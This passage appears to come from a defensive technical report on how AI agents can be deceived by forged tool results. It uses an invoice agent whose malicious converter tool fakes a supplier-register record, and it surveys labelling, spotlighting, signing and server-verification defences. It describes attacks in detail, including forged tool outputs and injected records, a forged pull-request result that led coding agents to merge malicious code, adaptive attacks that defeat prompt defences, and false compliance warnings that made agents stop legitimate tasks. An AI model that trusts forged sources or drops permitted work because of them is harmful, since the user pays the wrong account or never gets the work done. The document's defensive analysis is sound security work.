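Position may explain part of this. The chat formats of all three model families put the tool definitions in the system or developer message, so the real policy sat beside them and the labelled copy came after them. In formatting tasks, which had no task tools, the drop didn't appear in any configuration, and on gpt-oss the real role even helped. The experiment shows that the system role protects a policy less than its place at the top of the ranking suggests, but it doesn't show that models generally trust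 labels more than roles. These formats also put the converter's description of its own tool in the same message as the company's rule about account numbers.

The instructions were short and synthetic, and larger hosted models may behave differently. Tests of two sources at a time can also be misleading. Laddha and colleagues found that ranking sources from pairwise conflicts often failed to improve predictions for conflicts among three or five sources, especially on Qwen 3. An agent with several tool servers usually faces conflicts among more than two sources.

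### Notes from a "verified source"

A forged register answer can mislead a model just by crediting a false fact to a source the company trusts, without including any instruction. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) measured how much such an attribution can influence a model.

In one experiment, eight models answered trivia questions. Each model then reanswered the questions it had gotten right, this time with a one-line note that gave a wrong answer and credited it to a verified source. In every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, the note changed 45–88% of the correct answers to the wrong one.

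Every version of the note gave the same wrong answer, so the answer alone can't explain why their effects differed. On all five open-weight models, a hedged suggestion changed the fewest answers and the "verified source" wording changed the most, though the order of two intermediate wordings varied. In most of the models, attributing the wrong answer to a source also had more effect than attributing it to a user who claimed to be an expert.

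Deference to sources and deference to users seem to be partly separate inside the models. Kumar and Chopra identified the direction in which a source note shifted a model's activations and removed that component. On three open-weight models, this cut agreement with the wrong source by 64 to 78 percentage points. Removing the corresponding direction for user claims cut that agreement by at most 11 points. Shifting the activations from "source" towards "user", without changing the text, removed more than half of the gap between the two cues. A model trained not to flatter its users may therefore still defer to a false source.

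In the trivia tests, the models had given the right answer before they saw the note. The invoice agent doesn't already know a supplier's account number and has no obvious reason to doubt a plausible one, so an official-sounding source would probably influence it at least as much as it influenced those models.

When Kumar and Chopra placed the note inside a block formatted as a retrieved document, removing the source direction still reduced agreement with the note by about 20 to 31 points. They didn't test agents acting on live tool results.

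### One level for every tool

The usual remedy for conflicting instructions is an instruction hierarchy. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) compares language models to an operating system that runs every program, including a stranger's, with full privileges. Operating systems solved that problem with levels of access, and the paper proposes training models to follow the higher-ranked instruction when two conflict. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) maps the message types of four interfaces, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to three privilege levels, with system messages at the top, user messages in the middle and tool results at the bottom.

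The register and the converter therefore share the lowest level. Developers have trained models to guard the boundary between tool output and user messages, but models still often fail when the converter's text imitates a user message. No such boundary separates the converter's text from the register's answers, so models may be at least as easy to fool about which tool wrote a text as about whether the user wrote it.

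This is an inference, and there are reasons to doubt it. A model might detect the forgery from the missing call to the register, or from the tool's name in formats that include it. Training against injections might also make models wary of anything inside a result that looks like a message boundary, which would catch the cruder forgeries. In favor of the inference, a forged record already sounds like tool output, so its style doesn't conflict with its markers. *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026) also speculates that models trust tools because tool results are usually the best available evidence in training.

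The company's rule does create a difference between the two servers. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes authority that a higher-ranked policy delegates to a tool, as the rule does for the register, from authority that a document merely claims, as the forged passage does. A test prompt in *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) similarly tells the model that tool content varies in authority and that it should consider where information came from. Both approaches depend on the model correctly identifying the origin of content, which the forgery is meant to prevent.

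No published experiment seems to directly test whether one tool can forge another tool's result. The closest is probably *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which tested open-weight models on 450 tasks that each had one correct next action. A statement was added to the context and marked as coming from either a trusted current record or an untrusted external source. When the statement competed with the correct action, the trusted version lowered the model's score for that action by 2.08 (in log-odds) and the untrusted version lowered it by 1.10, so marking the statement as untrusted rather than trusted roughly halved its influence.

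The effect on actions was smaller. Changing the label changed the action in 5.4% of cases with a competing statement, and switching it from trusted to untrusted corrected more actions than it made wrong. An explicit policy about which sources to trust, much like the company's rule, reduced the rate of errors caused by untrusted statements from 14.9% to 9.5%. Most of that reduction came from two models, including Mistral, whose error rate fell from 20.8% to 2.7%. DeepSeek's error rate hardly changed.

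Liao and colleagues also removed valid evidence. In one task, the user had authorised two bags, but an outdated preference was for four. A small Qwen model correctly chose two. It chose four when the authorisation was removed, and two again when the outdated preference was removed as well. This pattern appeared in only 2.4% of comparisons, but it resembles the attack on the invoice agent, which never receives the register's real number. The tests marked sources in plain text rather than using separate tool connections, and the tasks were built to be difficult, so the rates are weak evidence of how agents behave in ordinary use.

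One obvious way to address this inference is to give models more privilege levels. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes tags that attach a privilege number to any stretch of text, regardless of its role. A host could rank the register above the converter, and the register's account field above the note that a supplier fills in. The host would have to stop servers from writing these tags themselves. The scheme also ranks only instructions, so a model would need to apply the same ranking to facts such as account numbers.

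Models don't yet reliably follow declared levels, even for instructions. Laddha and colleagues tagged each instruction with a tier from 1 to 6 and told the models to follow the lower-numbered tier when instructions conflicted. Thinking helped most of the Qwen models. For example, it raised Qwen3.5-122B-A10B's score from 75.67% to 95.44%. Qwen3.5-27B with thinking scored highest, at 98.51%, but its score fell to 87.08% for conflicts between just two tiers when replies that followed neither instruction counted as failures. No configuration kept even two tiers in the right order in 95% of its usable replies.

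## Marking each result's origin in the model's context

The host can identify which connection each result arrived on, so it can label the result with its origin in the text the model reads. This label is a more reliable sign of origin than the result's style, as long as the converter can't copy it convincingly.

### How a host writes the label

Suppose the converter has just returned the invoice text with the forged register record below it. A careful host would take these steps before showing any of it to the model:

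1. Take the origin from the connection. The host looks up the connection in its own settings and finds `converter`, the name the company's administrator typed. It ignores `serverInfo` and everything in the result.
2. Clean the text. The host removes or rewrites anything that resembles one of its own markers or a special token, in every field the model will read, including structured data and error messages.
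3. Wrap the text. Once the result has arrived, the host generates a random value and puts it in a marker before the text and another after it. The converter can't have copied this value, because it didn't exist when the converter replied.
4. State the server and its trust level in the opening marker. For the converter, this might be a note that the text establishes only what the invoice states. The system message explains how to read the markers.
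5. Keep the label when the model summarises the text or the host stores it.

Some agent programs already do parts of this. According to its documentation page *prompt injection*, the open-source agent OpenClaw wraps outside content in markers with a source line and strips typed copies of special tokens used by Qwen, Llama, gpt-oss and other model families. For some attached files, the source line reads only "External", which wouldn't distinguish one outside tool from another. *A2AS* (2025), a proposed security framework for agents, uses tags that give both the origin and the trust level. Engineers can also use these tags to log, for example, every input from one chosen tool.

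The wrapper code in openskynet's *external-content.ts* generates eight random bytes for each piece of content. With 2⁶⁴ possible values, an attacker has no realistic chance of guessing the right one. The converter could still learn an old value if the model copied a marker into the arguments of a later call, so each result needs a new value.

The fifth step is the hardest because a summary may combine the invoice with the register's answer. The safe choice is to label the summary with the least trusted source the model had read before writing it, since even sources the summary doesn't mention may have influenced it. But under this rule, the register's number ending in 4417 gets the converter's label as soon as the model summarises the two results together. The company can avoid this by having code save the number separately with the register's label, or by requiring the agent to query the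 register again before it pays.

Labels can also disappear through programming mistakes. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested a defence that tracks where data came from. When a model extracted a value from a tool result, the defence didn't copy the result's label to that value, so untrusted values passed the later checks. They concluded that this was a bug and reported it to the developers.

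### Forged data inside a labelled result

Choi and colleagues study attacks in which a model mistakes untrusted data for trusted data. If *I* is the instructions, *T* the trusted data, *U* the untrusted data and *A* the attacker's text, the attack succeeds when

LLM(*I*, (*T*, *U* ‖ *A*)) ≈ LLM(*I*, (*T* ‖ *A*, *U*))

where ‖ means that one text is embedded in the other. The model behaves almost as if the attacker's text were part of the trusted data. With an injected command, it would behave as if the text were part of *I*. The converter's forged record is an attack on *T*, since the agent still does the job the user asked for, but with the wrong account number.

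One demonstration resembles the invoice attack. A developer asks a coding agent to review a pull request (a proposed change to a software project) and merge it if it is safe. The attacker's description of the change contains a forged call to the tool that fetches the code, followed by a forged result showing harmless code. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI could each mistake the forged result for a real one and merge malicious code without fetching it.

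Here, one tool's result contains a forged result from another tool, a case the role-spoofing experiments didn't test. Both tools came from GitHub and the attacker was an outside contributor, so this isn't one server imitating another. Choi and colleagues don't give a success rate for this demonstration.

They did measure how well cleaning and random values work. Six models from the second half of 2025 had to extract or count items in tool results, and some of the results contained forged fields. Without a defence, the attack succeeded 31.3–43.3% of the time on results in JSON. The quotation marks in those forgeries were already escaped with backslashes, but the models often treated them as structure anyway. On GPT-5.2, even forgeries with dollar signs in place of quotation marks worked 38.8% of the time, compared with 41.8% for escaped quotation marks. A filter that looks for exact copies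 of a marker will therefore miss imitations that can still fool a model.

The success of a forged record depended more on reproducing the whole structure than on matching the exact punctuation. Incomplete forgeries succeeded only 11.8–20.0% of the time, so a converter whose operator knows the register's format has an advantage.

Stripping all quotation marks, brackets and similar characters from untrusted fields cut the attack success rate on JSON to 0–3%. It also removed those characters from links and file paths, and accuracy on ordinary tasks fell from 81–85% to 68–72%. Choi and colleagues also tried adding six random characters to the end of each field name and telling the models to trust only fields with the right ending. This cut the attack success rate to 0–3% as well, with a smaller loss of accuracy, at most about seven percentage points.

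The attacks on JSON almost always failed even when the attacker had the correct random value, so secrecy can't fully explain the failures. The extra instruction or the unusual field names may have made the models parse the structure more carefully. Secrecy clearly did matter on simulated web pages, where random identifiers replaced the button numbers. An attacker without the right identifier never succeeded, but one who had it succeeded 60–100% of the time.

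Random field names gave weaker protection in longer agent tasks. Choi and colleagues added 108 forged-data attacks to AgentDojo and ran them on GPT-5.2. The attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time without an added defence and 28.7% with random field names. Planted commands succeeded only 0.2% of the time on the same undefended agent, so its resistance to commands gave it little protection against false data. Most of the attacks that still worked against random field names added an item to a list, such as a false transaction in a history that the agent had to add up. The agent counted the false item despite its wrong field names.

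Random field names suit an honest tool that returns an outsider's text, such as the register with a supplier's note. They do little against a dishonest converter, which can return a real field called `account_number`. The host would then add the correct random value to the converter's field. The company has to rely on the label around the whole result, which affects the forgeries in the invoice example as follows:

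| Forgery | Effect of the host's marking | What the model still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| An exact copy of the host's markers around a false register result | The host removes the copy, and any old random value would be wrong anyway | Very little |
| A loose imitation of a boundary between results | The filter may miss it, but it lacks the current random value | Notice that the value is missing |
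| A record in the register's format, with no boundary | The label above it names the converter | Apply the label to the account number |
| A claim that the converter checked the register | The label names the converter | Refuse to accept the converter's word for it |
| A false record in a supplier's note | The label correctly names the register | Distinguish the note from the checked fields |
| A false promise in the converter's tool description | None, unless the host labels descriptions too | Recognise that the converter wrote the description |

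The marking mostly stops the forgeries in the first two rows. The forgeries in the next two rows contain no false boundary for the model to notice, so it still has to apply the origin label to every line.

### Marking every word

A long result can put hundreds of lines between the label and the forged record. A host can repeat the signal throughout the text instead, an idea that Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, developed at Microsoft. Spotlighting changes untrusted text so that the model can recognise it anywhere, and adds an instruction not to obey commands in it. It has three variants:

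- Delimiting puts a marker at each end of the text.
- Datamarking also puts a marker between the words, usually by replacing the spaces.
- Encoding rewrites the whole text in a code the model can read, such as base64.

Hines and colleagues tested delimiting, datamarking and encoding on 1,000 synthetic documents, each with a planted command to reply with a single keyword. On GPT-3.5-Turbo, delimiting cut the attack's success rate by about half. In a summarising task, datamarking reduced it from about 50% to 3.1%, and encoding to zero. GPT-3.5-Turbo often misread the encoded text but GPT-4 handled it well, so the researchers recommended encoding only for the most capable models.

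They advised against delimiting, since anyone who learns the markers can type them. For datamarking, they suggested a new random string for each request. An attacker has a 1 in *Nᵏ* chance of guessing a string of *k* characters drawn from a set of *N*, or about 1 in 24 million for five characters from a set of 30. The host should also vary where it inserts the string, because an attack written without spaces would otherwise stay unmarked. For encoding, a simple letter-substitution code is risky because an attacker can send text that the substitution turns into a readable command.

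These models date from 2023, and the attacks were very simple. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) also raises doubts about why spotlighting worked. The defence it describes inserted a marker every eight characters into the parts of an email that an attacker could control. This worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of the planted command, which made the model less likely to read it as a command. The converter's forged record contains no command to break up. The model must also be able to read an account number despite the markers, or the honest invoice would be useless too.

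Spotlighting also separates untrusted text from instructions, not one tool's text from another's. If the host marks the register's and the converter's results in the same way, the marks don't show which server each result came from. The host could give each server its own string, or mark only the converter's text, but Hines and colleagues didn't test either.

Hines and colleagues compared the underlying problem to old telephone networks, which sent control tones down the same line as callers' voices. Some callers learned to imitate the tones and made free long-distance calls. Telephone companies eventually moved the control signals to a separate channel. Hines and colleagues thought language models needed something similar, but in 2024 they saw no straightforward way to build it.

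### Attaching the source to each token

A model converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that the rest of the network processes. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) explains why markers in the text can't guarantee that instructions stay separate from data. Markers made from the ordinary vocabulary have the same embeddings whoever writes them. The network also receives each token's position, but this doesn't show who sent the token. A tag would avoid both problems if no text could produce it and it survived unchanged through every layer of the network.

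The paper describes *ASIDE* (2025) as an early version of this. ASIDE gives every token two possible embeddings, one for use in instructions and one for use in data. The software chooses between them according to where the text came from, so the converter's text gets the data version whatever it contains. (The probe detector built by Edelman and colleagues only reads the role a model has already assigned, whereas this method changes what the model receives.)

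ASIDE has only these two classes, however, so it would mark the answers from both the register and the converter as data. The company would need a model with a separate embedding for each trust level, and someone would also have to train it to rely on the more trusted source when two disagree about a fact. A company that uses a model through a provider's interface can't make these changes itself.

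*LTBD* (2026) takes a less drastic approach, teaching the model four special delimiters that mark trusted and untrusted regions. In tests, an attacker who knew the delimiters and forged them in five patterns gained almost no advantage over a plain injection. However, the model had seen these patterns in training, and Edelman and colleagues' fine-tuning tests suggest that such training may not carry over to new kinds of forgery.

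### Signed labels

A host can also sign its labels. In *Prompt Fencing* (Peh, 2025), the software wraps each part of the context in a "fence" that records its type, source, trust rating and time. It then signs the content and this information with a secret key. A gateway checks the signatures just before the text reaches the model and rejects the whole prompt if it finds a forged fence.

Peh tested planted commands and forged fences on models from two providers. The attacks succeeded in 260 of 300 cases without fences and in none of 300 with them. But the models couldn't check signatures themselves and had only a written instruction explaining what the fences meant. So the signature protects the label until the model reads it, and after that the method depends on the model just as an unsigned label does.

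For the invoice, the gateway would reject a converter result that contained a forged fence. It would accept a forged register record with no forged fence, because the record would sit inside a genuine fence that correctly named the converter. The host's signature shows only that the host wrote the label and that nobody has changed the label or the content since, not which server sent the text.

### An experiment with false labels

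An attacker can forge a label if nothing authenticates it. *The Envelope Layer* (2026), a study of messages between agents, compares such a label to the sender's address in an email header, which anyone can fake. More attacks succeeded with realistic forged labels, even when the system prompt declared all incoming content untrusted.

Xiao (2026), in *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, tested false labels in a different kind of attack, where the harm is an agent refusing legitimate work. The agents had to complete document tasks, such as sending out an approved report. Each document contained a false warning that it was under a compliance hold, and a tag in the document's record gave the warning's trust level. Their instructions were to check any warning from an unverified source against official records or the document itself, and to continue if nothing confirmed it.

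Xiao compared three conditions. In the first, the tags were truthful. In the second, the tag falsely marked the warning as verified and authoritative, but the official records still showed the document as approved. In the third, Xiao also changed the official records to show that the document had been withdrawn. The table gives the share of tasks that each agent failed to complete, which Xiao counts as stopping:

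| Condition | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful tags | 0% | 27% | 0% |
| Forged tags | 0% | 20% | 7% |
| Altered official records | 100% | 93% | 93% |

With altered records, stopping was the correct response, since the records really did show a withdrawn document.

The forged tags seem to have made almost no difference, but there are several reasons not to rely on this result. The main set had 15 pairs of tasks, and each agent attempted each task once, so a single task changes a result by about seven percentage points. GPT-5.4 also failed two of the 15 tasks when there was no warning, which may account for some of its 27%. The forgery was also poor, because the tag marked the warning as verified while the warning's own text still described it as unverified and from a source with low trust.

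The agents could also check the warning against the official record, which contradicted it, and they did so in the runs that Xiao inspected. Xiao supplied all the tags as part of the experiment, without authentication, so the results don't show whether a real host could keep its tags accurate.

A second setting used 16 pairs of tasks about writing and publishing documents. With forged tags, Gemini's rate rose from 25% to 38% (from four tasks to six), while DeepSeek's fell from 25% to 19% and GPT-5.4's fell from 62% to 50%. With so few tasks, these changes could easily be due to chance.

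The converter's forgery would be harder to resist than Xiao's forged tags, because it imitates the official record and gives the agent a reason not to look up the real one. Xiao's results do support the simple precaution of instructing the agent to query the register before every payment, even if the answer already seems to be in the context. The number ending in 4417 would then appear under the register's label, next to a conflicting number under the converter's.

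### Attackers who adapt to the marking

Hines and colleagues tested spotlighting with fixed attacks, written without regard to the defence. A real attacker can revise an attack after seeing its result. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences this way in *The Attacker Moves Second*. One of their methods has a language model propose variations on an attack, keeps the most successful ones and repeats.

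On AgentDojo, fixed attacks against spotlighting succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Nasr and colleagues also held an online contest in which over 500 participants produced 265 successful attacks against spotlighting. The search also raised attackers' success rate against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, from the 2% its developers had reported to 96%.

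The 95% figure probably applies to the weakest form of spotlighting. *RAISED* (2026) describes AgentDojo's version, which puts the same pair of symbols around every tool result and tells the model not to follow instructions between them. If Nasr and colleagues used that version, they broke the variant that Hines and colleagues had advised against, and their result doesn't directly measure how well random markers work. The *LLMail-Inject* challenge used a stronger form, with random endings on the delimiters and a random string in place of spaces, but its organisers kept the exact delimiters secret from the contestants.

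Random markers might not have changed the outcome much, though. Nasr and colleagues found no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked with and without prompt-based defences. One successful attack, against a related defence that repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, presented the attacker's task as a step the agent had to complete first. Because this attack doesn't imitate a marker, it can work even when the model can identify exactly where the untrusted text begins and ends.

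A more recent comparison found a smaller effect. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested an undefended model and seven defences, including spotlighting. On the small model Qwen3-4B, the highest attack success rate, averaged across the defences, rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, it rose by 11.5 percentage points. These averages cover quite different defences, so they don't show how much the rate rose for spotlighting alone.

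In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker made more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets from models under nine defence configurations. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that did not fail was a filter in ordinary code that checked each reply before the user saw it. It allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks. Code can search a reply for a known secret quite easily, but it would need the right account number from the register to catch a wrong one.

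These adaptive tests targeted commands and secrets, not labels that show which server supplied a fact. A model trying to follow the company's rule might use such a label more reliably than it resists a persuasive command, especially if its training includes an instruction hierarchy that ranks sources. But the model can read the converter's label, ignore it and write the number ending in 9082 into the payment call. The payment tool receives the account number without the label and pays it, unless a rule the model can't override checks where the number came from.

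## Verifying which server sent a result

The host's label is correct only if the host has identified the right server as the source of the result. When the company's administrator typed `register` beside a web address, the company assumed that its own server would answer at that address and keep offering the approved tools. Checking these assumptions involves four separate questions, and a mechanism that resolves one usually doesn't resolve the others.

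| Question | What can answer it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Which machine answered? | The encrypted connection | Whether the company meant to trust that machine |
| Who published the server? | A registry name tied to a domain or account, or a signed admission document | Whether the publisher is honest |
| Is the tool definition the one the company approved? | A stored hash of the definition, or the author's signature on it | What the tool returns |
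| Does this result answer this call? | The connection and request number, or a signed result | Whether the result is true |

### Which machine answered

The host normally connects to a remote tool server through TLS, the encryption behind `https` addresses. The server presents a certificate for its domain and proves that it holds the matching private key. After that, nobody on the route can read or alter the messages. The converter's operator could answer at the register's address only by taking over the company's domain, stealing its key or tricking a certificate issuer.

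Getting a certificate for a domain that looks like the company's is far easier than getting one for the real domain. Metere (2026) points out in *Attested Tool-Server Admission* that a certificate for a malicious domain is still valid. TLS confirms that the host reached the address in its settings, but someone still has to make sure that address is correct.

The protocol's authorization rules mostly help a tool server identify who is calling it. They build on OAuth, a standard that lets a program act on a user's behalf. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that an authorization server issues an access token, the host presents the token with its requests, and the tool server checks it. The host can't use this token to verify which server is answering. Draft text from Model Context Protocol also makes authorization optional and advises against using these rules for servers that the host starts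 on its own machine.

The July 2026 revision tightened the rules in six places, which *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) describes. For example, if an authorization server's response includes its name, the host must now check that name against the one on record. The host must also not send credentials from one authorization server to any other. These changes protect the company's credentials from a false authorization server, but none of them adds proof of origin to a tool result.

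Statistics about authentication can mislead for the same reason. *MCPS* (Sharif, 2026), a proposal for signing MCP messages, cites a scan of 518 servers in which 41% had no authentication. Presumably anyone could call those servers. That is a serious problem for their owners, but it wouldn't help the converter pose as one of them.

### Who published the server

The official MCP Registry, which opened as a preview in September 2025, ties each server's name to a GitHub account or domain that the publisher must control. Under its 2025 rules, a publisher must log in to a GitHub account to use a name that starts with `io.github.` followed by that account's name. To use a name based on a company's domain, the publisher must post a record that only someone in control of the domain can publish.

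A stranger could still register a server called `supplier-register-official`, but the full name would begin with the stranger's account or domain. This helps only if the host displays the full name and the reader knows which account is the right one. The registry also checks the publisher when the entry is added, not when a result arrives, and anyone who installs a server from a web guide bypasses the registry. Rostamzadeh and colleagues list registries and the software supply chain among the parts of MCP with persistent gaps in their defences.

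Even a confirmed publisher may be one that the company never agreed to use. Metere's software, mcp-attested, adds an admission check, described in a preprint from May 2026:

1. The server publishes a short signed document at a fixed address on its own domain. The document names the server, its publisher and the most sensitive class of data it may handle. It can also list the domains for which it is valid.
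2. Before the first tool call, the host looks up the signing key among keys that the company stored in advance. It refuses the server if the key is unknown, has expired or lacks approval for that class of data.
3. The host verifies the signature, compares the data class with what the job requires and checks the domain.
4. On every later call, the host repeats these checks and confirms that the tool is on the company's list for that server.
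5. The host logs each decision in a chain of entries, so that anyone who later alters or removes one leaves a trace.

In strict mode, a failed check blocks the server. In the more permissive mode, the host gets a warning and may choose to continue.

This would keep an unknown server away from the invoice agent, but it doesn't rank the servers already admitted. The data class limits what a server may receive and doesn't measure how reliable its answers are. Because the converter reads confidential invoices, it may well need a higher class than a register of account numbers that suppliers print on every bill. A host that used the class to choose between 4417 and 9082 could easily accept the wrong server's answer.

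In Metere's tests, the host denied all 31 attempts to get around the tool list and rejected all 12 invalid documents. A language model, Llama 3.2, then generated 27,025 distinct variations on tool names and 14,378 forged documents, and the host rejected every one. These totals are weaker evidence than their size suggests, because the host accepts only an exact name or a valid signature, and clever wording produces neither. The smaller set of tests was probably more useful, because it exposed a weakness in how an earlier version tied a document to its domain. The tests counted denials and leaked network calls but did not measure delay.

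Metere reports that mcp-attested runs in production in both editions of Enclawed, the agent software it came from. Submitting it as an MCP extension and adding a way to revoke a single document are still future work. Public servers don't yet publish such documents. Google's Gmail server, which prompted the project, has none, so Enclawed relies on its own signed connector and the list of allowed tools. For now, a company that uses public servers would get most of the benefit from the list, which needs no cryptography.

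### Whether the tool definition has changed

A company can detect a changed tool definition by pinning it. The host computes and stores a hash of the approved definition, a short string that changes if any character of the definition changes. Whenever the host fetches the tool list, it computes a new hash and compares it with the stored one. Pinning would have revealed the swapped fact-of-the-day tool in the Invariant Labs demonstration.

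The March 2026 version of MCPS includes pins of this kind. Its hash covers the tool's name, description and input format, and the author's web address, but not display titles, icons or annotations, even though the draft's summary refers to the full tool object. The converter's operator could therefore retitle `convert_document` as "Supplier Register" on the user's screen without changing the hash. A host that makes its own pins can avoid this by hashing everything the server supplies about the tool.

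MCPS stores the first hash it sees, so a definition that was malicious from the start becomes the approved one unless somebody reads it first. When a hash changes later, the host can alert the user, reject the tool or accept the new version. Rejecting is safest, but the agent then stops working each time an honest developer corrects a spelling mistake. Sharif makes alerts the default at the lower security levels and rejection the default at the higher ones. In the draft, hashes are compared at each new connection, but MCP has since dropped its sessions, so comparing on every fetch makes more sense.

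The author of a tool can also sign its definition. Bhatt, Narajala and Habler proposed this in 2025 as the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI), in which the provider signs each version and the user must approve changes. Model Context Protocol (2026) doesn't list signed definitions among the changes for the July revision, so a host can't expect to receive them.

A signature shows whether the change came from the tool's author. This helps when someone else hosts the tool or an intruder has altered it. In the invoice example, however, the converter's operator is both the author and the attacker, and can correctly sign a malicious definition. Sharif warns against treating a valid signature as evidence that a tool is safe. A pin protects the company better here because it flags a change no matter who made it. But the operator can also leave the definition unchanged and put the forged register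 record in the next result.

### A signed answer from the register

On a direct connection, TLS and the request number already tie the register's answer to the call. A signature is useful when the answer passes through intermediaries on its way to the host, or when the company wants to check it again later.

Suppose the company has put its servers behind a gateway that an outside firm runs, and an attacker now controls the gateway. The attacker can read and change everything that passes through it, but doesn't have the register's private key. The attacker also owns a shell company that is a supplier, so the register holds a genuine record for it with the account ending in 9082.

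The register signs five things:

σ = Sign(*k*, (*c*, *t*, H(*a*), H(*r*), *τ*))

Here *k* is the register's private key, *c* the call identifier, *t* the tool name, *a* the arguments, *r* the result and *τ* the time. H is the hash function. The check works like this:

1. The host generates a random call identifier and sends it with the tool name `find_supplier` and the supplier's name.
2. The register looks up the supplier, signs the five fields and returns the signature with its answer.
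3. The host takes the register's public key from its own settings, where the administrator stored it at installation. It ignores any key that arrives with the message, since the attacker could supply a key too.
4. The host compares the identifier and tool name with its record of the call. It hashes the arguments it sent and the result it received, checks that the time is recent, and verifies the signature over all five values.
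5. If any check fails, the host discards the result. The model sees only an error message that the host wrote.

Leaving out any one field gives the gateway an opening:

| Field left out | What the gateway could do |
|---|---|
| Hash of the result | Change 4417 to 9082 in a genuine answer |
| Hash of the arguments | Ask the register about the shell company under the same call identifier, then pass on the signed answer with 9082 |
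| Tool name | Send the arguments to another of the register's tools, such as one that returns account changes staff haven't yet approved |
| Call identifier | Replay a recent answer about the same supplier from just before staff corrected a wrong account number |
| Time | Replay an old answer, if the host numbers its calls from 1 each day and the same number comes up again |

The time adds little during a call if the identifiers are random, because no old answer will have the right identifier. It matters more for stored results. If the agent saves the signed answer and reuses it for next month's invoice, the signature will still be valid, and only the time will show that the answer is a month old.

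The host and the register must also write the data the same way before they hash it. Sharif gives the example of 1.0, which one common programming language writes as 1 and another as 1.0. The two versions have different hashes, so a genuine answer would fail the check. MCPS avoids this with a standard format that fixes the order of fields, the spacing and how numbers are written.

The host has to do all of this itself because a language model can't reliably compute a hash or verify a signature by reading text, and it may receive a reformatted version of the answer instead of the original bytes. The model could call a verification tool, but it would still have to choose the right key, copy the values correctly and use the tool's verdict. The converter can influence each of those steps through the text it returns, for example by claiming that the signature is valid. The model doesn't have to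 do any of this if the host checks the signature before passing on the result.

### What MCPS signs

MCPS is the closest of these proposals to the signed register. Each party has a "passport", a document that ties its public key to a web address. A trust authority signs the passport, and a company can run its own trust authority. Every message carries the sender's passport number, the time, a random value, and a signature over those three items and a hash of the whole message. The receiver rejects messages more than five minutes old, allowing one minute for differences between clocks. It also rejects any message whose random value it has seen before.

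An MCP response contains the request number and the result but not the tool name or the arguments, so the signature on the response doesn't cover the name or arguments. On a direct connection this hardly matters, because the host also signs its request and the register can detect any changes to it. But if an auditor examines a stored response six months later, the signature shows that the register sent the number 4417 but not which supplier the host asked about. The register could fix this by repeating the supplier's name in its result.

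The draft has five "trust levels", which mainly rank how thoroughly someone has verified a server's identity. A passport that a server signs for itself always gets the lowest level. The highest level also requires a security audit by the trust authority and a check that nobody has revoked the passport. A converter could earn a high level and still have no authority over account numbers, so the company would need to keep its own ranking separate from these levels.

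A related preprint, *MCPS* (2026), reports an overhead of less than two milliseconds per message, though this is the project's own figure. Even ten times that would be small compared with the time a model takes to choose its next action. Managing the keys would probably be a bigger burden for a company, since someone has to issue, store, replace and revoke them for every server.

MCPS has no official standing so far. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, whose records list the March version as an individual submission. The revision Sharif published on 21 August 2026 still has the client and server agree on MCPS during the opening handshake, which MCP had removed in July. The revision could work with the many programs that still use the older protocol, but it needs changes before it can work with servers that support only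 the current version.

### Gateways that merge servers

When the register, the converter and the payment tool are all behind one gateway, TLS proves only that the host reached the gateway. The gateway added the `register` prefix to a result named `register_find_supplier`, and the host can't check that the prefix is accurate.

MCPS as written in March wouldn't reveal the original sender either. The host must reject a passport whose web address differs from the one it connected to. The register's passport contains the register's address, but the host connected to the gateway, so the host would reject a result that the gateway passed on unchanged. The gateway would have to sign with its own passport, and the host would learn only that the gateway had sent the result.

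The host can still verify the register's signed answer when it arrives through a gateway, because the host checks it against the register's stored key whatever route it took. But many gateways rename tools, renumber requests or reformat results, and any of these changes would make the check fail. The gateway would need to forward the original answer and call details alongside its own version.

*What is the NSA MCP security baseline?* (McClellan) lists trust chains between clients, gateways and servers among four requirements it attributes to May 2026 guidance from the US National Security Agency. For the invoice agent, there is an easier way to get a trust chain. If the company runs the gateway itself, the gateway can record each result's origin as a host would. If an outside firm runs it, the company can connect the host directly to the register and the payment tool, and leave only less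 trusted servers behind the gateway.

### Servers on the host's own machine

Many tool servers are programs that the host starts on the same computer. These have no domain or certificate. The host can identify which program answered, but it has much less information about who wrote that program.

Web-based identity works poorly for local servers. The mcp-attested document is hosted on the server's domain, and a local program may not have a domain. MCPS is meant to work over local channels too, but its passports are tied to web addresses, and when the server is local, the host has no address to compare with the one in the passport.

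The company can instead check the program before starting it. It can record a hash of the installed file or verify the publisher's signature on the package, and fix the version so that the next start doesn't download a new one without notice. These checks cover only the code on the disk. Some local programs do little more than forward calls to a remote service, which can change at any time.

### Forgeries inside a signed result

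Suppose every check is in place, and the converter has a valid certificate, a verified publisher, an approved definition and its own signing key. It returns the invoice text followed by a forged register record that gives the account ending in 9082, and signs the whole result. The host correctly confirms that the converter sent this text in answer to this call and that nobody has changed it since.

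The converter could also put a fake signature inside the forged record, or even a real signed answer from the register about the shell company, if it has obtained one. The host should therefore verify signatures only on answers to calls it made to the register. The host never made the call that the embedded answer belongs to, so it won't accept that answer as a reply. However, the model might still read the official-looking record and treat it as genuine.

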